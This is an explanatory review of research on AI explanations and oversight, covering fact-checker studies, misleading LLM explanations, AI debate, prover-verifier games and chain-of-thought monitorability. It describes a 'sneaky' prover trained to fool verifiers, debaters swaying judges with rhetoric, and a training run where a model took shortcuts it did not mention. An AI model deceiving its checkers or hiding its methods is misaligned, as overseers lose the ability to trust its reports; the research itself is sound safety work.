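The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. Across all groups, they used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. People without an explanation were much more likely to open every document, so some people seem to have read the explanation in place of some of the documents. The groups that saw explanations weren't clearly worse at spotting errors, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of a few points. Other people used the explanation and the documents together. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

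Explanations did better here than in Si and colleagues' study, and the design may account for some of the difference. In earlier studies that offered links to sources, people clicked on them only 10% to 28% of the time. Here the documents opened inside the task, participants had up to five minutes per claim, and the instructions said that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants also saw a wrong verdict half the time, which gave them much more reason to be careful than an editor whose evaluator is wrong once a week.

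The certainty figures could give readers a reason to doubt a verdict. The AI rated one claim about windmills "false" with 31% certainty. A system that is only 31% sure a claim is false would normally call it true, so a careful reader might have rejected the verdict on the number alone. Participants used verdicts less often when the stated certainty was low (47% against 63%).

The figures also can't go straight into the formula for final accuracy. Someone who chooses more research may still reach the wrong answer, and a newsroom would still have to pay for the research. Warren and colleagues asked about research because participants in an early version, who had to say whether each claim was true, mostly read the documents and ignored the AI. When the evidence is short and at hand, people may not need the evaluator's verdict.

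People who have access to documents may still judge them badly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several found documents with statistics more credible, even though they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. An evaluator that quoted the 40% figure and left out the other five routes might look especially trustworthy to these readers.

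### Explanations for the wrong verdict

An evaluator usually justifies a wrong verdict as fluently as a right one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how much more a wrong label sways people when it comes with such a justification. They had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because" for true headlines and "This is true because" for false ones. The 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then revise their ratings.

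A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a supporting explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, a little under half of the label's own effect in each case.

Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But misleading explanations would produce bigger changes even if people found both kinds equally convincing, because ratings have more room to move in the wrong direction. Somebody who already gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a misleading one.

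Bad logic did make some wrong verdicts less convincing. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. "The report found a 40% cut on all six routes, so the claim is true" is valid, although its premise is false. "The transport department published the report, so the claim is true" is invalid even if the department did publish it. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed it less if the explanation was invalid, by 0.35 points, about as much as an explanation had added on average. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference.

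A reader who knows nothing about bus lanes can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, but needs evidence to find a false premise. In this experiment, even people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after reading a misleading explanation.

GPT-3 was already an old model when the paper appeared, and the researchers selected its most relevant explanations, so the results are weak evidence of how often an evaluator would mislead people. An explanation can also mislead without being intended to. A fact-checker that misreads the transport report and defends its mistake gives the reader the same kind of text as one that is trying to deceive.

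### Letting two AIs argue

If a single explanation makes people agree too readily, another approach is to show them an opposing explanation too. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner. Developers could then train the systems by rewarding the winner, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

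In a debate about the bus-lane post, the first system might say that an official report records a 40% cut. The second would answer that the cut was on only one of the six routes, and quote the sentence that says so. The judge can then check that sentence instead of the whole report. Debate can make verification easier in this way because each side has a reason to look for evidence against the other. When the question is which of two stories is better, there may be no such sentence to find, and the more persuasive system could win.

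Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In that setting, debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But when the debaters had no private text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early success may therefore have come from quotations that gave the judge new information.

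*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also tested debate, on a topic where people already hold strong views. The human judges held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and assessed disputed claims about it. After debates, they were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

Debate may work less well as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. Debate was the most successful of the four for a given gap, but all four became less reliable as the stronger AI improved.

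Carro and colleagues tested debate with people who often started out wrong. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

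The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is modest, since guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in this version, too few to show that 57.6% is clearly better than guessing. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this change was not significant in the paper's own test. Groups did better. When several judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

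Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. When copies of one model discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, but the pattern reversed in panels of different models.

### Can a debater win by style?

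*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges while the facts of the case stayed the same. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both gave an account of the case, made an argument and replied to the other side. The 369 judges hadn't read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them.

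The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and replies to exploit a particular bias, by relying on an early impression, adding length, using logical fallacies, or using technical jargon. They rewrote the text of the side accusing the culprit in half of these debates and that of the other side in the rest.

On average, the rewriting moved judges towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would now choose that side. Each of the four techniques had an estimated effect between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment can't show which ones work.

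The researchers also selected the debates, keeping a rewritten one only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure how far selected rhetoric can move people, and an ordinary debater might move them less. But training a debater to win would reward it for finding rhetoric that works.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story was always run in the same order, so each figure comes from only two stories. In some of them, the first speaker may have had the stronger case. Running every story in both orders would settle whether the order itself made the difference.

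If the two groups were about equal in size, judges were right about 52% of the time overall. The stories were hard by design, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had most often thought guilty. Even so, debate didn't help these judges much in finding the truth. The experiment had no group that read a single explanation, so it doesn't show that debate is worse than one. A lone explainer could use the same jargon and fallacies, and nobody would answer them.

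The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it (48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else). Among the 242 who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others, who often discussed motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. Better judges may look for physical evidence, or it may just have been decisive in these stories. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they choose. The judges of these detective stories couldn't look anything up, but the judge of the bus-lane debate would also need the transport report, because a debater can misquote it.

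## What does it cost to make an answer easy to check?

In a debate about the bus lanes, a judge has to check what two systems write about somebody else's claim. The judge's job would be simpler if the model that made the claim had written it in a form that others could check. But a model trained to write checkable answers may get fewer of them right.

Suppose a chatbot says bus lanes cut journey times by 12% on average, and lists six percentages as its working. An editor with the transport report and a calculator can check the answer, even if the chatbot reached it some other way. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns how the model arrived at its answer, right or wrong, and an answer can have either property without the other.

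### A counterexample that came without an explanation

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. Two different inputs could then never have the same output.

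On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced a counterexample that came from work with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives it as a map that turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A brief calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and another that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, with x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2, the last number in the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Since three inputs share an output, the map cannot be reversed, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions, though it is still open in two. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*,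 verified the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle in an entry dated 20 July. They report that checks in a similar program, Lean, appeared the same day.

Tao calls the verification extremely quick but thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. The determinant of a map like this could have more than a thousand nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, and the polynomials have far fewer coefficients to adjust.

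The announcement didn't explain where the map came from. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that people could check it but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Explanations soon followed, including one by Tao that starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Most cubics are the product of three different linear polynomials. Any of the three can be the linear polynomial in the pair, and the product of the other two is then the quadratic, so three pairs give the same cubic. Yet someone who already knew roughly which pair was used could recover it exactly from the cubic. With some restrictions on the pairs, three ordinary coordinates are enough to describe them, and multiplication becomes a counterexample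 to the conjecture. Tao admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why the coordinates work out.

van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives a different kind of story. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. The paper makes the simplest available choice at each step and arrives at essentially the same map. But van den Essen chose the starting point after looking at Alpöge's map, so this is a route that a mathematician with a good hint could have taken. It isn't a record of what Claude Fable 5 did. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, can explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them.

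None of this was necessary to establish that the conjecture is false, but the explanations were useful for further work. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) works out a construction based on a geometric explanation from 23 July. The construction gives counterexamples in every dimension above two, and the number of inputs that share a typical output can be made as large as one likes.

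A counterexample is unusually easy to check, much like the certificates that Fok and Weld compare explanations to. If the conjecture had been true, its proof might have run to hundreds of pages. Most answers take extra work to make checkable, and that work may conflict with getting them right.

### Are understandable models less accurate?

People argued about a similar conflict before language models became common, mostly over models that use a table of data to predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. An interpretable model of this kind is simple enough for a person to follow, like a short list of rules. Many researchers assumed that such models had to be less accurate than complicated ones.

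Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models people can understand are necessarily less accurate. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but Rudin reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes are just as accurate. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

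Rudin also argues that understanding a model can help people make it more accurate. She was on a team trying to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. With the data as it stood, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team got much larger gains from models it could understand, because these helped it find errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had produced it.

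Broader comparisons don't show a consistent penalty either. An INSEAD Knowledge article describes a study of nearly 100 datasets by one of its authors and a colleague. A more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them, which implies some loss on the rest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks, in which the best complicated models beat the main transparent one by less than 5% on average. It also covers *It's Just Not That Simple*, a public policy study by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, which found no direct trade-off but also found that supposedly interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain.

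*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) helps explain this mixture. It treats interpretability as a restriction on which models a developer may choose, and shows that the restriction can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. If one of the most accurate models is simple, requiring simplicity doesn't reduce accuracy. If data are scarce, it may even help, because a complicated model can fit noise in the data. But if the true pattern is complicated, a simple model will miss some of it. The restriction can also increase the computation needed to find a good model.

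So understandable models are not always less accurate. But this evidence has little bearing on a language model that solves problems in writing, because nobody can reduce such a model to three rules. Developers can only try to change what it writes, and accuracy fell in the main experiment that tried this.

### Training a model to convince a weaker one

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a language model to solve school maths problems by rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

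The researchers then tried a prover-verifier game, an idea that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The prover is a large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct, and it stands in for a person who couldn't have solved the problem alone. The goal is to have two properties at once:

- Completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts its solutions.
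- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Either player could pass half of this test by being useless. A verifier that rejected everything would be perfectly sound, for example. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real models only come close to them, through repeated rounds of training:

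1. The verifier learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives new problems, each with an instruction to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and the cycle repeats.

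The sneaky role exists to find the verifier's weaknesses. In one late example, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet of wall with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution is neatly laid out but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, so the flatmates need four gallons and pay $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. A verifier trained on many such solutions has to check the arithmetic, because neat writing no longer indicates a correct answer.

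Accuracy suffers partly because of how the reward is calculated. If the prover writes four solutions to one problem, each solution's score is how far the verifier rates it above or below the average of the four.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | +2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Correct and fairly convincing | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
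| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier can't follow loses as much as an obviously wrong one, and more than a wrong solution with a score of +0.5, which loses only half a point. The prover therefore learns to avoid correct methods that a small model can't follow. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any maths.

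The size of the verifier mattered too. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier a tenth that size made training unstable and led to gibberish. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check.

### What people could check, and the tax

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds to say whether each solution was correct. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before any of this training, and it solved many more problems.

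It is encouraging that the game's effects carried over to people, since none of its rewards came from them. But 45 seconds is very little time, and people given five minutes might have coped better with the longer solutions. The main test also left out the sneaky prover's solutions, which appeared only in a pilot with ten people. They got worse at spotting the errors in later rounds, but they had seen the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If the decline is real, the game trains a model to deceive well in addition to writing clearly, and the people checking its work don't get the practice that the verifier gets.

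The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its answers easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the prover trained in a prover-verifier game and 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

Whether that loss of accuracy is too large depends on what happens to wrong answers. Suppose users can't check the 80% model's answers, so they accept all of them. Out of 100 answers, they accept 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Suppose they can check the 60% model's answers, and they accept nine in ten of the right ones and two in ten of the wrong ones. They then accept 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and have 38 problems left to solve in some other way. The 60% model is the better choice if a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one.

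The true loss of accuracy may be smaller than these figures suggest. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, and the helpful one became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky role was interfering with it. The prover also had to work out the answer and demonstrate it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues accept that this may have made the trade-off look worse than it is.

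A more basic limitation is that a developer must already know the right answers to reward the prover and train the verifier. School maths problems come with answers, but an editor's verdict of "misleading" is open to dispute. A newsroom that used this method on such verdicts would train its prover to agree with whoever wrote the labels.

### Splitting the work between two models

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the final answer. A sneaky translator tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and it sees the correct answer so that it can avoid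 it.

They also changed the definition of completeness. The original definition requires the prover to solve every problem, while theirs only requires the verifier to accept the solution whenever the answer is right. A model can therefore write checkable solutions and still get some problems wrong.

The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6 |
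| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The legibility tax almost disappeared, but this is unsurprising because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which made it about as accurate as the solver. Whether the translations are easier to check is a harder question, and Kim and Lee didn't test it with people. They publish examples and observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

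The comparison also puts the ordinary game at a disadvantage. In Kim and Lee's version of that game, the model had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first, which they say may be another main cause of its low score. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. Newer models can solve school maths problems easily, so these results don't show whether translation would work on problems that are hard for them.

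Another problem is that the solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator had to keep those answers too. Ideally, the translator would make the error in a wrong solution obvious, but the reward doesn't clearly encourage this. When the solver is wrong, a translation loses 2 points if the verifier rates it less convincing than average, and always loses less than 2 if the verifier rates it more convincing than average.

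### Is a translation still an explanation of the answer?

Mathematicians often find a result through pages of scribbles and then write a clean proof. Readers don't mind that it omits the scribbles, because they want to know whether the theorem is true. Similarly, the fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed publish orderly articles about research that may have been chaotic. A translation that passes a careful check justifies the answer in the same way, wherever the answer came from.

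The translation may not describe what the solver did. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness in the usual sense, because a translator could replace the solver's whole method and still meet it.

Suppose the six bus routes carry different numbers of passengers, and an editor asks a chatbot for the average cut in journey time per passenger. The chatbot averages the six percentages without weighting them by passenger numbers and gets 12%, which happens to be right. A translator then writes out the correct weighted calculation, so the editor can check the 12% and safely publish it. But a developer who reads the same translation will think the chatbot knows how to calculate weighted averages, when it may get the next city's figures wrong.

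Rudin objects to using a second model to explain a first. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, she argues, people could use the explanation and discard the original. If it doesn't, it will sometimes be wrong about what the original did. This is a good reason not to treat a translation as a description of the solver. The objection is weaker for a maths solution, because a reader can check each step without assuming anything about the solver.

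Translation also has an advantage over training the solver to be clear, because it leaves the solver's working unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues warn that putting pressure on a model's working may teach it to hide its intentions. Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run that fits this warning, in which an accidental penalty on the model's written reasoning was followed by a rise in shortcuts that the model didn't mention. With translation, a developer can keep both texts, giving the translation to people who need to check the answer and searching the original for signs of bad methods. Writing the translation does take more computation.

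### When the more accurate model is harder to follow

A model's reasoning may be easy to follow even if the company that made it didn't train it to be legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how legible the reasoning was for 12 models that reason in writing before they answer. It used 84,396 pieces of reasoning about competition maths, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in law school entrance exams.

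Roytburg and colleagues measured how useful a stronger model's reasoning was to weaker models. They gave two small models the first part of the reasoning and had them finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts. They call the resulting score transfer utility. Suppose they stop after every tenth of the text, and a small model gets the answer right whenever it has seen at least 60%. It is then right at five of the ten stopping points, so the reasoning scores 50%. If the stronger model skips the important steps and only states the answer at the end, the small model may be right only when it has seen everything, for a score of 10%.

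More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, got 81% of problems right but came eleventh for transfer utility, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B got 76% right and came ninth. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate model and came first, so an accurate model can still write reasoning that weaker ones can use. Models that wrote more also tended to score higher. The ranking stayed similar when the researchers used only the text before the answer first appeared, which suggests the pattern didn't arise just because some reasoning gave away the answer early.

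They also asked weak models to judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. The table shows how well the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini found wrong reasoning about maths. The score combines how many of the errors it found with how often it was right when it flagged an error, and 1 is perfect. The strong models made some of the errors themselves, and a larger model inserted the others.

| Model whose reasoning it judged | Inserted errors | The model's own errors |
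|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The score was 0.63 for GPT-OSS-20B's own errors, so the more accurate of the two sibling models was harder to check. A terse style may partly explain this, but the weak model checked GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning fairly well when the errors were inserted. A stronger model's own mistakes may be subtler, or come from harder problems. Either would make it harder to supervise strong models with weak ones, but clearer writing would only fix the problem of style.

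On the science questions, transfer utility was no longer linked to successful checking once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that the weak models lacked the facts they needed.

Developers can't rely on ordinary reward models to train a model to write reasoning that a weaker one could use. Roytburg and colleagues tried two scalar reward models and one process reward model on problems that all 12 models had solved, and the reward models' scores had almost no relation to transfer utility.

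Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reached a more favorable conclusion about some of the same models. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained every necessary step. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% on the first measure and 96.7% on the second. The two studies can both be right, because reasoning that a knowledgeable reader follows easily may be too hard for a model with 1 or 4 billion parameters. Gemini, as a strong model, may also have filled in missing steps and rated incomplete reasoning as complete. Neither study tested whether people could find errors in the reasoning.

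A translator might help with a model like GPT-OSS-120B, but if the reasoning leaves out a step, the translator has to work it out. It then needs to be nearly as capable as the model it translates, and it can make its own mistakes. The companies behind the leading commercial models release only summaries of the models' reasoning, which is why Roytburg and colleagues left those models out. People who use them already read something like a translation, and they can't compare it with the original.

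## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Readers who can't see how a model reached its verdict can still check its explanation against the reasons a person gave in the same case, the verdict it is meant to support, the sources it cites, what later happened, or the results of acting on it. (Checking it against the process that produced the verdict tests its faithfulness.) An explanation can do well on one of these checks and badly on another, so a score for "explanation quality" means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared the explanation with.

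### Reasons that people gave

Two LLM judges can pick the better response equally often and still differ in how well they judge. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tried to capture the difference with rationale consistency, the share of a human expert's reasons that the judge also gives. They measured it in four steps:

1. An expert compares two responses, says which is better and writes down why. GPT-5 splits this text into separate reasons and drops vague praise and repetition.
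2. The judge compares the same responses and lists its five most important reasons before its verdict.
3. Another language model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the expert's, so a vague remark can't count several times.
4. The total is divided by the number of reasons the expert gave, and the result is averaged over all cases.

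In one case, a user asked for adverts for something called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. The expert preferred response B and made four points. Response A left out the name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the expert's four points, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini made none. It praised B's emoji and the heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", but it didn't check the length of A's adverts.

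The best of the 19 models scored only about 40%. Although o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but the name is misleading because nothing in the results suggests that o3-mini meant to deceive anyone. Training a model with such a judge is risky because the model could learn to put "Under 100 Characters" above an advert of any length.

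When a judge scores 40%, some of the other 60% of its reasons may still be good, because the expert may have missed something. The expert can also be wrong. One of the expert's four points depends on whether the limit for the adverts was 100 characters or 100 words, which the user never specified.

Wang and colleagues also trained judges to give the experts' reasons. The reward was a score for the reasons, set to zero if the verdict was wrong, so a right verdict with none of the experts' reasons also earned nothing. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the model's verdicts began to contradict its own reasoning. The table shows rationale consistency as a percentage.

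| Training | Cases like those in training | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

The rise from 25% to 37% hardly carried over to creative writing, though training on verdicts alone clearly did damage there. Training on verdicts alone also taught the judge to pick a winner and praise it without comparing it to the other response. The share of reasons with this flaw rose from 18% to 62%, but fell to almost zero when the reward covered reasons too. Rewarding both also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone.

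Rationale consistency measures how many of the expert's reasons a judge found, so a judge with no limit on its list could raise its score by mentioning everything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use an F1 score, which also counts the claims that match nothing. Suppose a person gave 5 reasons, the AI's critique makes 8 claims, and 3 of them match. Then

share of the person's reasons found = 3/5 = 0.60

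share of the critique's claims that match = 3/8 = 0.375

F1 = 2 × 3 / (8 + 5) = 6/13 ≈ 0.46.

If the critique had eight more claims that matched none of the person's reasons, it would still cover 60% of them, but its F1 would fall to 6/21, or 0.29. With only the three matching claims, its F1 would be 6/8, or 0.75.

Li and colleagues average this score over cases in which every model they compare chose the right response, so the explanations all support the same correct verdicts. The scores were low. A 12-billion-parameter judge scored 0.19 when trained with their full method and 0.15 when trained without the reward for good critiques. But F1 penalises a true claim that the annotator didn't mention as heavily as a false one, so catching an arithmetic error the annotator had overlooked would lower a critique's score.

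Human reasons are also expensive to collect. Li and colleagues had them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training comparisons, so they trained a second model on those 12,000 to write a checklist of points a good critique of any new pair should cover.

### Checking the reasons against the case

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score each explanation for soundness, coverage and decision support, using the task and the two responses but no human explanations.

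Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether the new bus lanes made journeys faster. Chatbot A says the lanes cut journey times by 40%, while Chatbot B says journey times fell by 40% on one of six routes. An LLM judge prefers Chatbot B's answer.

Soundness measures whether the judge's claims are true and its inferences valid. A program splits the explanation into claims and records how they depend on one another. A conclusion is only as sound as the weakest claim it depends on, so if the judge mistakes six routes for sixteen, everything it infers from that number loses marks too.

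Coverage is the share of the important issues, by weight, that the explanation deals with correctly. A language model that hasn't seen the explanation lists up to six important issues and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. Suppose it lists A's false generalisation (weight 3) and B's failure to name the route (weight 1). If the explanation deals correctly with the generalisation but never mentions the missing name, its coverage is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

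Decision support measures whether the stated reasons are enough for the verdict. For general questions, correctness and following instructions each have a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a judge prefers chatbot B to chatbot A and shows that B is better on correctness and instructions, but doesn't compare them on completeness or clarity. The score is then calculated for the worst case, in which A wins on both. B's lead is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which becomes (1 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge had shown that the chatbots tied on completeness and clarity, the score would have been 0.80.

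The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. If every claim is sound, the overall score is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 0.60, or about 0.77. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is also zero.

Sun and colleagues used these scores to train judges to prefer the better of two explanations for the same correct verdict. The share of reasons whose conclusion didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The explanations' match with human reasons also rose from 0.21 to 0.26, on a version of the matching score that Wang and colleagues use as a training reward. The training used no human explanations, so this closer match is good evidence that the scores measure something real.

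In another test, Sun and colleagues edited one response to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's explanation changed with it. One 8-billion-parameter judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. An explanation that responds to the text is better than a formulaic one, although they accept that their tests don't establish faithfulness. The coverage score also depends on the model that lists the issues. If that model's list omits the other five bus routes, an explanation that omits them too can get full marks.

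### Does the explanation fit its verdict?

An explanation should at least support its verdict. One fact-checker failed this test when it reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was refuted and then entered "supported". But passing the test is little evidence that the verdict is right. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better response or a tie on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and explained each choice. Twelve AI judges then did the same task.

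Human readers read 390 of the judges' explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the question or the responses, and said which verdict each one expressed. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers named that wrong verdict 87% of the time and the right one 2%. In most of the other cases they couldn't tell.

The 2% had to be low, because an explanation that clearly supports response A can't also support B. Mikhailov and colleagues make the same point about a similar automated score. The 87% is more informative, because it shows that the judges usually argued clearly for their wrong verdicts instead of hedging or contradicting themselves. Coherence is therefore no sign that a verdict is true, though a contradiction is still a good reason to check it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations even fitted its verdicts slightly better than the annotators' fitted theirs (86.9% against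 82.7% on an automated measure of coherence).

"Wrong" here means the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work somebody else had reviewed. On a criterion such as which response sounds more natural, some of these disagreements may be differences of taste.

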